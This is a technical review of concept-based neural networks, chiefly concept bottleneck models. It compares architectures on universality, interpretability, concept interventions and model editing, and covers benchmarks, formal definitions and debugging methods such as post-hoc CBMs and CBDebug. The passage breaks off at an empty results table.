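# Concept-based neural networks: four criteria for judging them and how the main architectures trade them off

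## Concept-based models and four criteria for judging them

A concept-based model is a neural network that predicts named, human-understandable concepts and uses them in its final prediction. An ordinary image classifier predicts a bird's species directly from the pixels of a photograph. A concept-based model also predicts attributes such as "black wings" or "hooked beak", and its species prediction depends at least partly on them. A person can therefore look at the attributes behind a prediction and correct any that are wrong.

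Researchers built concept-based face and animal recognisers in 2009, before the current wave of deep learning, but end-to-end neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the approach with a simple method for turning any neural network into a concept-based one. Much of the work since then has gone into fixing the shortcomings of that design.

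Opinions differ on what a good concept-based model should do. Debot, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning*, compare architectures by four properties: whether the model can represent any classifier, whether people can read its predictions, whether correcting one concept usefully changes the rest, and whether people can edit the model itself. Most architectures have only some of these properties, and explaining why requires a little notation.

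### From photograph to concepts to species

Suppose the photograph shows a crow. Write $x$ for the photograph, $y$ for the species, and $c = (c_1, \dots, c_k)$ for the $k$ concepts, where $c_j$ is 1 if the bird has attribute $j$ and 0 if it does not. The concept encoder $g$ maps the photograph to predicted concepts $\hat{c} = g(x)$, perhaps 0.97 for "black wings" and 0.02 for "white belly". The task predictor $f$ maps those numbers to a species. In the 2020 architecture, the concept bottleneck model (CBM), nothing else reaches the task predictor, so the whole model is

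$$\hat{y} = f(g(x)).$$

(Some papers write CBNM for this architecture and use CBM for the whole class.) To build one, Koh and colleagues take an ordinary network, resize one layer to $k$ neurons, and add a training penalty that pushes each neuron to match its concept. The order of computation matters because, in a network that predicts concepts and species side by side, overwriting the "black wings" output doesn't change the predicted species.

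The encoder needs training examples labelled with concepts as well as species. Experts can supply the concept labels, or a large pre-trained model can generate them, which is cheaper but less reliable. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, tested whether three vision-language models, which process images together with text, could correctly rank copies of one handwritten digit coloured in steadily deeper red. All three models produced rankings far from the true order. Two of them gave answers that depended on which image of a pair came first, so their comparisons did not form a consistent ranking.

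A predicted concept can be hard, meaning it is 0 or 1, or soft, meaning it is a score. The score is either a probability, such as 0.97, or a logit, the unbounded number that a sigmoid function converts into a probability. A designer can get hard concepts by thresholding the probabilities at 0.5. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes another method, which samples several sets of hard concepts from the predicted probabilities and averages the resulting task predictions. Soft scores preserve the encoder's uncertainty, but they also allow leakage, which is information in a concept's score that the true concept label does not contain.

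Koh and colleagues train their model in three ways. Let $L_C$ be the loss on a concept and $L_Y$ the loss on the species. In independent training, the task predictor learns from the true concept labels and the encoder learns separately, so the two parts meet only when someone uses the finished model. In sequential training the encoder learns first and the task predictor then learns from the encoder's outputs, which lets it adjust to the encoder's habitual errors. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

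$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})), y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x^{(i)}), c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big].$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight joint training gives the concepts. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, the model becomes an ordinary network with a narrow layer, and as $\lambda$ grows without limit, the result approaches sequential training. On bird photographs, the joint model misclassified about 20% of the test set, compared with 24% for the independent and sequential models and 17.5% for an ordinary network. However, *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* notes that joint training makes later corrections to concepts less effective.

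Accuracy also depends on whether the concepts contain enough information. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, expresses this condition using mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. A concept set is complete when $I(Y; X \mid C) \approx 0$, meaning that once the concepts are known, the photograph adds almost nothing about the species. With an incomplete set, such as one that has no concept for scales, an animal classifier will do poorly on reptiles. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept sets are usually incomplete outside the laboratory, because concept labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every attribute that a future task will need. That seems right, and it explains why so many designs depart from the pure bottleneck.

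The usual departure is a side channel, any route by which input information reaches the task predictor without passing through the named concepts. The prediction then has the form $\hat{y} = f(\hat{c}, z)$, where $z$ is another function of $x$. Koh and colleagues used the term in 2020 and observed that a side channel stops a person from changing one concept in isolation. The side channel can be an embedding, meaning a list of numbers without assigned meanings. It can also be as small as a single choice, as in several architectures where a neural network called a selector reads the input and picks the rule or formula that the task predictor will apply.

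Researchers disagree about how to classify a selector. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, treat it as a side channel and hold that no side channel is interpretable. De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, argue that a model with a selector stays transparent because the chosen formula operates only on concepts. Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete, since a person could follow every step of the rule that turned "black wings" into "crow" without knowing why the selector picked that rule.

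### The benchmarks

Four datasets recur in experiments on these models. CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011) has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and Koh and colleagues use 112 of its yes-or-no attributes as concepts. CelebA has about 200,000 celebrity faces with attributes such as blond hair or a beard. In MNIST-Addition, the model receives images of two handwritten digits and must output their sum, with the digits as concepts. *CEBaB* (2022) is a text dataset of short restaurant reviews. Its concepts are the sentiment labels for aspects such as food and service, and the model uses them to predict the overall rating.

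The datasets test different things. Debot and Marra treat CelebA's concepts as insufficient for the task and MNIST-Addition's as sufficient, so missing information cannot explain a model's failure on MNIST-Addition. CUB's original attribute labels are noisy, and Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote within each species. If more than half the crows in the data are labelled as having black wings, every crow gets that label. A photograph of a crow whose wings are hidden is therefore still labelled "black wings", and the encoder can predict the labels well by recognising the species and outputting its usual attributes.

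### Universal classifiers

A universal classifier can represent any mapping from input to label that a neural network can, whatever concepts it is given. Suppose the only concept is "black wings". A CBM with a hard concept then passes one bit to its task predictor, so it can predict at most two of the 200 species in CUB. In general, $k$ hard concepts allow at most $2^k$ different outputs, so even seven (128 combinations) are too few to cover every species. A universal classifier must work even with that single concept, so some input information must bypass the concept values. Debot and Marra likewise conclude that the models they study are universal because of their side channels.

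Researchers can test for this property in two ways: with a mathematical proof, or by training the model on smaller and smaller concept sets and measuring its task accuracy. When Debot and colleagues ran this experiment on MNIST-Addition, their own hierarchical model and an earlier graph-based one stayed accurate as concepts were removed, while the CBM and a stochastic variant of it did not. The experiment is useful even when there is a proof, because a proof shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. For example, Debot and Marra found that a rule-based model failed to use its theoretical expressive power in practice until they changed how it learned its rules.

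Universality concerns the whole path from input to label, while concept-to-task expressivity is the range of functions from concepts to label that the task predictor can represent. A model can easily have one without the other. For example, suppose a label is true when exactly one of two concepts is true (the logical XOR). The concepts fully determine this label, but a linear task predictor, which predicts "yes" when $w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + b > 0$, cannot represent it. To get the two "yes" cases right, it needs $w_1 + b > 0$ and $w_2 + b > 0$, which together give $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$. To predict "no" when both concepts are false, it needs $b \le 0$. But then $w_1 + w_2 + b > -b \ge 0$, so it wrongly predicts "yes" when both concepts are true.

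Debot and Marra point out that if the linear predictor in this example has a side channel, training can store "first but not second" and "second but not first" in two of the side channel's neurons, and the linear layer only has to add them. The model then solves the task and is a universal classifier, even though its task predictor has learned nothing about XOR. So a side channel can make up for a task predictor too simple to combine the concepts, as well as for information missing from the concepts. A simple, readable predictor may therefore rely more on its side channel than an opaque one would, even when the concept set is complete.

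### Two senses of "interpretable"

Debot and Marra distinguish two meanings of "interpretable". A model has functional interpretability when the mapping from concepts (and any side channel) to the label takes a form people can read, such as a linear sum, a short logic rule or a small decision tree. It has representation interpretability when it computes the prediction only from quantities that have a human meaning.

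In their example, a linear task predictor receives the concepts plus one extra neuron from a side channel, and training has put the answer itself into that neuron. The linear layer gives the neuron a large weight and every concept a weight of zero. The resulting formula is easy to read, but it amounts to "the species is whatever the extra neuron indicates", which explains nothing because nobody knows what produced the neuron's value. In the reverse case, the extra neuron holds a constant, and a many-layered network maps the concepts to the species. Every quantity behind the prediction then has a name, but no one can follow how the network combines them.

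Researchers usually judge functional interpretability by looking at the weights or rules and asking whether a person could follow them. The answer depends on the person, as Debot and Marra concede. Inspecting the formula is a poor guide to representation interpretability, because the same linear layer can rely mostly on concepts or mostly on unnamed neurons, and its reliance on those neurons varies from input to input. Debot and Marra's Sidechannel Independence Score measures this reliance directly.

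Neither sense fully covers how the model arrived at the concepts. In most concept-based models, an opaque network produces them. A user can learn that the model predicted "crow" because of "black wings", but not why it predicted "black wings". Debot and colleagues regard this as the main gap in earlier work, and their criterion of interpretable predictions applies to the concepts as well as the label.

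### Correcting concepts and editing models

In a concept intervention, a person replaces a predicted concept value with the correct one while using the model. If the encoder gives "black wings" a score of 0.1 for the crow, the user sets it to 1 and the task predictor runs again. The intervention changes a value inside the model, and Koh and colleagues distinguish this from a claim about causes in the world. In their example, swelling does not cause arthritis, but a model that has learned the correlation will still predict better once someone corrects its value for swelling.

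An expressive intervention also updates other concepts. Suppose glare makes the crow's plumage look grey, so the encoder misses "black wings", "black back" and "black tail" together. In a CBM, correcting "black wings" affects the species score but not the other two concepts, so the user has to correct each of them by hand. A model that has learned how these concepts depend on one another can revise the other two after a single correction. This saves the user work, but a mistaken correction may also spread to other concepts.

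To test interventions, researchers simulate a user's corrections by replacing predicted concepts with true labels, a few more at a time, and plot task accuracy against the number of corrections. The rise in task accuracy is the model's intervenability. Debot and colleagues plot concept accuracy instead, which suits the expressive criterion better, because in a model that treats concepts as independent, only the corrected ones can improve. A steep curve doesn't prove that predictions depend only on concepts, since, as Debot and Marra point out, a model can respond strongly to corrections while a lot of information about the task still flows through its side channel.

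A concept intervention fixes one prediction, whereas a model intervention changes the rules, weights, concept set or concept graph, and so how the model behaves on all inputs. For example, an ornithologist could add "and no red shoulder patch" to the learned rule "crow if black wings" to stop the model from calling red-winged blackbirds crows. Researchers test this criterion with editing experiments. In one, Debot and colleagues gave their model rules that define 18 of the MNIST-Addition concepts in terms of the other 10, and it kept its accuracy high with only part of the usual concept labels. This is the least standardised of the four criteria, because there is no agreed measure of how editable a model is, and a successful edit on one dataset shows only that editing is possible there.

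### The published scorecard

Debot and colleagues assess six architectures on the four criteria. The concept embedding model represents each concept with a vector instead of a single number. The stochastic CBM models how concepts vary together, and the causal concept graph model learns a graph that connects them. The Concept-based Memory Reasoner selects a learned logic rule for each input, and its hierarchical successor also applies rules to the concepts.

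| Architecture | Universal classifier | Interpretable predictions | Expressive concept interventions | Model interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model (CBM) | no | partly | no | partly |
| Concept embedding model | yes | no | no | no |
| Concept-based Memory Reasoner | yes | partly | no | partly |
| Stochastic CBM | no | partly | partly | no |
| Causal concept graph model | yes | no | yes | partly |
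| Hierarchical Concept Memory Reasoner | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The people who awarded the marks also built the only model with full marks. This is relevant to how the four criteria were chosen and how strict each one is, though it doesn't make the table wrong. The marks are also judgements rather than measurements, and only those in the first column can rest on a theorem. In the third column, the stochastic CBM gets a "partly" while the hierarchical and graph models get a "yes", even though Debot and colleagues describe the hierarchical model's response to corrections as similar to or better than that of the other two.

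The hierarchical model's "yes" for interpretable predictions looks generous. An opaque network still predicts the concepts at the root of the model's graph, and other networks choose which rules to apply using an embedding of the input. By the standard that Debot and Marra, two of the same researchers, set out four months later, that embedding is a side channel and the model is only partly interpretable in representation. The "yes" does reflect that the model extends functional interpretability from the label to most of the concepts, which no other model in the table does.

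A later table shows how much a method's ratings depend on which properties are scored. *The Standard Interpretable Model*, by Barbiero and colleagues (including two of the four researchers behind the first table), rates several dozen methods on six properties. In both tables, the concept embedding model gets full marks for expressivity and the CBM does not. But the newer table splits interpretability into three parts and gives the CBM full marks on two of them, while the older one gives it a single "partly". In both tables, the method that covers every property is one that the table's authors developed.

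### Other lists of criteria

Earlier researchers used different criteria. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, attribute three aims to the original CBM: interpretability, meaning that one can tell which concepts matter for the label; predictability, meaning that the concepts alone suffice to predict the label; and intervenability. They conclude that independent training may be the only one of the three training modes that achieves all three aims, because joint training in particular lets information about the label leak into the concept scores.

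Predictability, from the 2021 list, requires predictions to come only from the concepts, while universality, from the 2025 list, requires that accuracy not depend on which concepts the designer chose. No model can satisfy both with a poor concept set. The change reflects experience with incomplete concept sets more than any new argument about interpretability, and a reader who mainly wants to know what drove a prediction has good reason to prefer predictability.

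Espinosa Zarlenga's criteria are attractive because researchers can measure each one as a number. Task fidelity is the accuracy of the label, concept fidelity is the accuracy of the concepts, and intervenability is the improvement in the label as users correct concepts. These criteria don't cover whether a person can read or edit the task predictor, so an opaque network could score perfectly. The four criteria, however, omit concept fidelity, so a model could fully satisfy all of them and still describe a crow as yellow. Debot and colleagues report concept accuracy in their experiments but don't include it in their table.

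De Santis and colleagues add adaptability to the usual criteria of accuracy and interpretability. They treat readability as dependent on both the model and the reader, since people differ in the mathematics they can follow. In one version of their model, the user lists the permitted operations, such as addition and multiplication but not exponentials, and the training procedure searches for formulas that use only those operations.

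### Formal definitions of interpretability

All of these lists rely on a common-sense notion of "interpretable", but a small group of researchers has tried to define it more precisely. *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (Barbiero, Marra and colleagues, 2025) starts from a test in the spirit of Alan Turing's, under which a system is interpretable to a user who can interact with it and accurately forecast its outputs. In the paper's example, Donald Duck has lost the manual for a thermostat. He turns the wheel to 6, the display shows 1, and he is uncomfortable. In his own terms, the wheel setting means high heat, and high heat means discomfort, so his reasoning matches the result. If it matches for every setting, he understands the thermostat, even though he knows nothing about its electronics.

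The formal name for this agreement is inference equivariance. Let $m$ be the machine's mapping from one state to the next, $h$ the user's mental version of it, and $\tau$ the translation from machine terms to human terms. Simplified a little, the condition is

$$\tau(m(v)) = h(\tau(v)) \quad \text{for every state } v.$$

Translating and then reasoning must give the same result as reasoning and then translating, for every state of the variables. This is hard to check because $n$ yes-or-no variables have $2^n$ states, or about $5 \times 10^{33}$ for the 112 concepts of CUB. Barbiero and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the checking. The user can check one step at a time, such as the step from concepts to species, without also checking how the encoder found the concepts. The designer can also replace one complicated function with a collection of simple ones, only one of which is active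 for a given input, and show the user which one it is. The same work distinguishes semantic transparency, which means that the user understands the variables, from functional transparency, which means that the user understands the formula linking them. Debot and Marra build their own distinction on earlier notions like these.

Forecasting alone is too weak a definition of interpretability. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* that a user might predict a model's outputs correctly without understanding its internal behaviour. They keep inference equivariance and add three requirements. The model should compress its input to what the task needs, its concepts should have the meanings the user gives them, and its formula should belong to a family that the user can reason about. The compression requirement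 implies that, given the compressed variables, the input holds no further information about the label. If those variables are the concepts, this is the same as the definition of a complete concept set.

By June 2026 the requirements had become three, in *The Standard Interpretable Model*. Barbiero and colleagues express each as a symmetry, a property that stays the same when something else changes. Let $z$ be the input and $f$ now the whole model from input to output. The first symmetry concerns the meaning of concepts: whenever a change to the input makes an apple rounder in the user's eyes, the model's score for "round" must go up as well. How far it rises does not matter, since units are arbitrary. The second requires that

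$$f(\mathfrak{g} \cdot z) = f(z)$$

for every change $\mathfrak{g}$ that leaves all the concept scores alone. If turning the apple upside down affects no concept, it may not affect the prediction. The third limits how the output varies with the concepts to functions that the user can handle. For a user who thinks in straight lines, the value at $c$ must equal the average of the values at $c + \delta$ and $c - \delta$. The function $c$ passes. The function $c^2$ fails, because the average comes to $c^2 + \delta^2$.

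These symmetries correspond fairly closely to the informal terms. The first resembles concept fidelity but requires only the right order rather than exact values. The second is representation interpretability, and the third is functional interpretability. The third symmetry allows a formula's weights to depend on features outside the concepts, such as one straight line for red apples and another for green ones when colour is not a concept. The second rules out this dependence, leaving a single fixed formula.

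Barbiero and colleagues go on to claim that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of design. Their argument begins by conceding the loss. If $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction of the best fully interpretable model, then

$$I(Y; \hat{Y}) \le I(Y; C) \le I(Y; Z),$$

so such a model can never know more about the label than its concepts do, and the concepts can never know more than the input. They recover the missing part with a residual, their word for a side channel, and train it so that it cannot disturb the interpretable component. Switching the residual off then returns exactly the interpretable model that training without it would have produced.

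This improves on side channels that displace the concepts during training, but it doesn't fully support the claim. With the residual on, two inputs with identical concept scores can receive different predictions, which violates the second symmetry. The user gets both an interpretable model and an accurate one, but the accurate model's predictions still include a part that no concept explains.

The formal approach is more persuasive about evidence. Barbiero and colleagues distinguish three kinds of claim. Analysis can refute the first kind, which includes "this model's output depends only on its concepts" and claims about universality or the form of a task predictor. The second kind, which includes claims about intervention curves, needs experiments. The third kind concerns what people can do, such as predict or correct a model's behaviour on inputs they have not seen before, and only a user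 study can refute that claim.

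## The concept bottleneck model

The CBM is the simplest architecture in the scorecard, and most of the others are attempts to fix its weaknesses. Koh and colleagues tested it on bird photographs and knee X-rays. Their 2020 figures are dated, but they already show the design's trade-offs.

### The knee and bird experiments

The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), which collects data on patients at risk of knee arthritis. From 36,369 examples, the model had to learn to predict a severity grade from 0 to 3. Its ten concepts were signs that radiologists use to assign the grade, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. These concepts come close to defining the label, so the task suits a bottleneck unusually well.

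| Model | Knee grade (RMSE) | Knee concepts (RMSE) | Bird species (error) | Bird concepts (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential CBM | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint CBM | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

RMSE is root mean square error, so lower is better throughout. A standard network has no concept outputs, so Koh and colleagues measured its concept errors with linear probes, simple models they trained afterwards to predict the concepts from the network's internal layers.

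The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee dataset, but it reduced accuracy on the bird dataset by two to seven percentage points, depending on the training mode. Even a concept error of 3.4% over 112 concepts comes to about four wrong attributes per photograph, which is enough to confuse similar species. The probes did clearly worse than the bottlenecks on both datasets, so a network that was never trained on the concepts doesn't necessarily represent them in a form that is easy to read out.

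The knee model also needed less data. With about a quarter of the training set, the sequential CBM matched a standard network that had used all of it. The birds showed no such saving: the joint CBM had only a slight edge over the standard network when data was scarce, and the other two CBMs trailed throughout. Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation from a simplified case in which every relationship is linear. Let $d$ be the number of input variables, $k$ the number of concepts, and $\sigma_C^2$ and $\sigma_Y^2$ the amount of noise in the concepts and in the label. As the training set grows, the error above the unavoidable minimum obeys

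$$\frac{\text{excess error of the independent CBM}}{\text{excess error of the standard model}} \le 1 - \Big(1 - \frac{k}{d}\Big)\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_Y^2}.$$

With 10 concepts, 1,000 input variables and a label ten times as noisy as the concepts, the bound is 0.1, so the CBM has at most a tenth of the standard model's excess error. If the concepts are ten times as noisy as the label, the bound rises to 0.91 and guarantees only a slight advantage. The CBM therefore saves a lot of data when it uses a few cleanly labelled concepts, but not when it uses many noisy ones.

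A bottleneck can also reduce the errors that misleading backgrounds cause. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own type of scene, all robins against the sky, for example. They then reshuffled the scenes for the test. The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, and the three CBMs between 48% and 50%. Many species share an attribute such as "black wings", so it appears against many backgrounds and the encoder is less likely to confuse it with the scenery. Koh and colleagues don't expect the advantage to hold for every set of concepts.

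### Two ceilings on accuracy

Suppose the concepts describe only the colour of the plumage. Crows and ravens then share one concept profile, meaning the same list of zeros and ones. Suppose also that 60% of the photographs with this profile show crows and 40% show ravens. A task predictor that receives only the profile has to treat all these photographs alike. If it answers "crow" with probability $q$, its expected accuracy on them is

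$$0.6q + 0.4(1 - q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,$$

which is at most 60%, reached by always answering "crow". Over all profiles, the ceiling is

$$\text{accuracy} \le \sum_c P(c) \max_y P(y \mid c).$$

If the all-black profile covers a tenth of the photographs and the model classifies all the other birds correctly, its accuracy can't exceed 96%. More training data or a larger task predictor won't raise this limit, so the CBM is not a universal classifier. Raising it requires either another concept, such as tail shape, or a side channel.

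A CBM can also be inaccurate when its concepts are complete, as it is on XOR with a linear task predictor. The predictor can get at most three of the four combinations of the two concepts right, so its accuracy is at most 75% if the four are equally common. A more flexible task predictor does help here, because the concepts contain all the necessary information but the linear layer can't combine it.

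Both ceilings assume hard concepts. An encoder with soft scores might give "black wings" 0.97 for crows and 0.91 for ravens, and the task predictor could then tell the two apart. Soft scores can also let a linear layer compute XOR. Suppose the encoder outputs (0.1, 0.45) when both concepts are false, (0.6, 0.95) when both are true, (0.9, 0.1) when only the first is true and (0.45, 0.55) when only the second is. Every score rounds to the correct value, yet the linear rule "yes if the second score minus the first is below 0.2" computes XOR. The gain comes from leakage, which means that the scores carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. Margeloiu and colleagues had reported leakage in trained CBMs by 2021.

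### A linear layer or a neural network

A small neural network can compute XOR with two hidden neurons. One computes $\max(0, c_1 - c_2)$, the other computes $\max(0, c_2 - c_1)$, and their sum is 1 if exactly one concept is true and 0 otherwise. With enough hidden neurons, at worst one for each of the $2^k$ profiles, a network can represent any function of $k$ hard concepts. Such a network removes the XOR ceiling but does not raise the 60% ceiling.

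A neural task predictor is harder to read than a linear one. In a linear layer, "black wings" has a single weight for each species, and switching the concept on always changes that species' score by the same amount. The layer Koh and colleagues used for the birds has 112 × 200 = 22,400 such weights. That is too many to read in full, but an ornithologist could look through the 112 for crows. In a neural network, the effect of "black wings" depends on the other concepts, so there is no single weight to read or edit. The CBM is rated "partly" for interpretable predictions because a person can read a linear task predictor but not a large neural one, and the encoder is opaque in both cases.

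When Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer task predictor in their knee model with a more readable linear layer, accuracy before any corrections stayed about the same, but correcting the concepts helped less. They could not explain this. Perhaps the grade depends on combinations of signs, and a predictor can use those combinations only once the signs are accurate. Some later designs, such as the rule-based Concept-based Memory Reasoner, are attempts at a task predictor that can combine concepts and still be read.

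### Why a correction stays where it is

Concept interventions were the main appeal of the 2020 model. In the knee task, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with the radiologists' readings, in a fixed order chosen on separate validation data. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the error on the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Most of the readings came from a single radiologist. This suggests that one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, though Koh and colleagues say only careful studies with people could establish this.

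How well corrections work depends on the training mode. The independent CBM was slightly less accurate than the other two before any corrections, but the most accurate once all ten concepts were correct. Its task predictor had learned from true concept labels, which is what a correction supplies, while the other two had adapted to the encoder's imperfect outputs. When Koh and colleagues jointly trained a knee model with very little weight on the concepts ($\lambda = 0.01$), replacing the predicted concepts with their true values made the grade slightly less accurate.

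Correcting concepts took more improvisation on the bird dataset, because the task predictor in the sequential and joint models takes logits as input, and a logit has no natural value for "true". Koh and colleagues therefore set a corrected logit to the 95th percentile of its training values if the attribute was present, and to the 5th percentile if it was absent. Corrections helped more in a version of the joint model that used probabilities instead, but its error before correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. Koh and colleagues corrected only attributes visible in the photograph, in random order, so it took several corrections to produce a large gain.

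In all these experiments, a correction changed the label and left the other concepts alone. The encoder computes each concept from the photograph, and the photograph hasn't changed. No path leads from one concept to another. In terms of probability, the CBM treats the concepts as independent once the input is known:

$$p(c_1, \dots, c_k \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} p(c_j \mid x).$$

Suppose a blurred photograph is equally likely to show a crow, which has black wings and a black back, or a white gull, which has neither. The encoder correctly gives each concept a probability of 0.5. But multiplying these probabilities assigns 0.25 to each of the four combinations, including two that match neither bird. If a user then confirms that the wings are black, the back must be black too, yet the CBM leaves it at 0.5 and passes 1 and 0.5 to the task predictor. The encoder may well have learned in its inner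 layers that the two attributes go together. As Debot and colleagues observe, any such knowledge is inside the opaque network and is not available when a user corrects the network's output.

Koh and colleagues softened this limit for the birds by grouping related attributes, so that a single answer about wing colour set "black wings", "red wings" and every other wing colour at once. This is a practical fix, but the link between the concepts was supplied by the people who drew up the groups, not learned by the model. Correcting the wing colour still didn't change the model's predictions about the back.

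### Editing the weights of a trained bottleneck

A concept intervention repairs one prediction, and the same mistake returns with the next photograph. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, proposed editing the task predictor instead. Their post-hoc CBM starts from an existing image network and leaves its weights untouched. For each concept, they collect 50 pairs of images with and without it and fit a linear boundary between the two sets in the network's internal representation. The direction perpendicular to this boundary, $v_i$, stands for the concept. If $a(x)$ is the network's representation of an image, the score for concept $i$ is

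$$\frac{\langle a(x), v_i \rangle}{\lVert v_i \rVert^2}.$$

A linear layer then maps the scores to the label, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. If a concept has no labelled images, its direction can come from feeding its name to CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a common space. The resulting CBM needs no concept labels on its own training data.

With 170 concepts, the post-hoc CBM reached 52.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, compared with 70.1% for the original network. A hybrid version with a side channel recovered most of the loss and reached 68.0%. The side channel is a second linear layer that takes the network's full representation as input. It is trained to correct the first layer's errors after that layer's weights are fixed.

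The editing experiments used MetaShift, a collection of photographs of objects, sorted by what else appears in them. In one scenario, every training photograph of a table also contains a dog, but none of the test photographs of tables do. The model learns to use the concept "dog" as evidence for "table". The edit sets the weight of "dog" for "table" to zero. This reduces the total weight for "table" and puts it at a disadvantage against the other classes, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues also scale up the remaining weights. If the positive weights are 3 for "dog", 2 for "legs" and 1 for "wood", the edit removes the 3 and doubles the others to 4 and 2, which restores the original total of 6.

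Across ten such scenarios, setting the weight to zero raised average accuracy from 65.6% to 68.6%, and rescaling raised it to 75.0%. Fine-tuning on images from the test setting raised it to 85.9%, but this requires data an editor usually lacks. The hybrid model gained less from the same edits, improving from 65.7% to 71.3%, because information about the dog can still reach the label through the side channel.

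These edits relied on knowing in advance which concept was at fault. In a second experiment, 30 volunteers with a background in machine learning saw the ten concepts with the largest weights for a class and chose which to delete, without knowing what was wrong with the training data. They took 34 seconds per scenario on average and deleted between three and four concepts. Accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%, while deleting the same number at random lowered it to 60.4%. Every volunteer improved the model on average across the nine scenarios, but only eight volunteers improved it in every scenario. The hybrid model gained almost as much here, 9.4 points compared with 9.9, so a side channel doesn't always weaken an edit much.

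That is good evidence that people can spot a suspicious concept from its name, but it is less certain that the improvement is dependable. Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues, in *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, could generally reproduce the claims about accuracy and about doing without labelled concept data, but not the claim about editing.

A concept's score may also not measure the concept it is named after. An editor who deletes "dog" assumes that the score measures dogs. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept directions with random ones and got accuracy on CIFAR-100 similar to that of post-hoc CBMs with the same number of real concepts. Random scores work because each one is a weighted sum of the network's internal activations. If those activations vary in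 only $m$ independent directions, then $m$ or more random sums are generally enough to recover the activations, and the final layer can classify from there. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the concepts are real.

To check the concepts directly, Schmalwasser and colleagues used synthetic images of single shapes, for which the true colour, shape and texture are known. They learned the concept directions from pictures that looked quite different. The concept scores were 98% accurate on those pictures and 77% accurate on the shapes. A trained final layer still identified every object, but accuracy fell to 21% when they replaced it with the correct rule from concepts to objects, which showed that the trained layer had learned to identify objects from faulty scores. In another variant, where an object detector supplied the concept labels, the trained layer was again perfect, but the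 correct rule reached 4%, barely above the 3% expected from guessing. Deleting a weight by its concept name in such a model could therefore remove something quite different from what the editor intended.

Labelling errors do this damage when they are systematic, such as when a labeller marks a boat as present wherever there is water. Random errors largely cancel out in training. When Schmalwasser and colleagues flipped a quarter of the true concept labels at random, concept accuracy on the shapes was still 98%.

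### Why deleting a concept is not enough

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) gives two reasons why deleting a concept may not be enough. The remaining concepts may carry some of the same information, so a model that loses "forest" can still use "tree". The model may also have relied so heavily on the deleted concept that it never learned proper weights for the useful ones, leaving it little to base its predictions on. Ordinary retraining doesn't necessarily help, because the shortcut still works on the training data.

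Their remedy, CBDebug, begins with a person who looks through the model's concepts and marks the unwanted ones, such as every concept that describes a background instead of a bird. The method removes these concepts from the model, then runs the old encoder over the whole training set to record how strongly each one appears in each image. These scores serve as labels for every image, so the person only has to judge a handful of concepts.

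The next step reweights the images so that the unwanted concepts no longer predict the class. CBDebug makes a copy of the dataset in which it shuffles the class labels, which breaks any link between class and background. It then trains a classifier to tell shuffled pairs of label and background scores from original ones. If $\eta$ is the classifier's probability that a pair comes from the shuffled copy, the image gets the weight

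$$u = \frac{\eta}{1 - \eta}.$$

Suppose there are 100 training images: 45 waterbirds on water, 5 waterbirds on land, 45 landbirds on land and 5 landbirds on water. Shuffling produces about 25 of each combination. A waterbird on water is more common in the original data than in the shuffled data, so it has $\eta = 25/70$ and a weight of 25/45, or about 0.56. A waterbird on land has $\eta = 25/30$ and a weight of 5. After weighting, each of the four groups counts as 25 images, so the background no longer helps predict the class.

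With only five waterbirds on land, though, training depends heavily on those five photographs. CBDebug therefore alters some of the common images as well. The lower an image's weight, the more likely it is to add an unwanted concept, such as bamboo over a waterbird on a lake. The label remains "waterbird". For post-hoc CBMs, CBDebug blends in a generated picture of the concept, and for models whose concepts are image patches, it pastes in a patch. It then retrains the model on the altered and reweighted images, changing only the linear layer in a post-hoc CBM.

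Enouen and Galhotra tested the method with six people on two datasets, MetaShift again and Waterbirds, which pairs two classes, waterbirds and landbirds, with water and land backgrounds. They used a post-hoc CBM and PIP-Net, which learns recurring image patches as its concepts. They measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of class and background for which the model is least accurate.

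| Method | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
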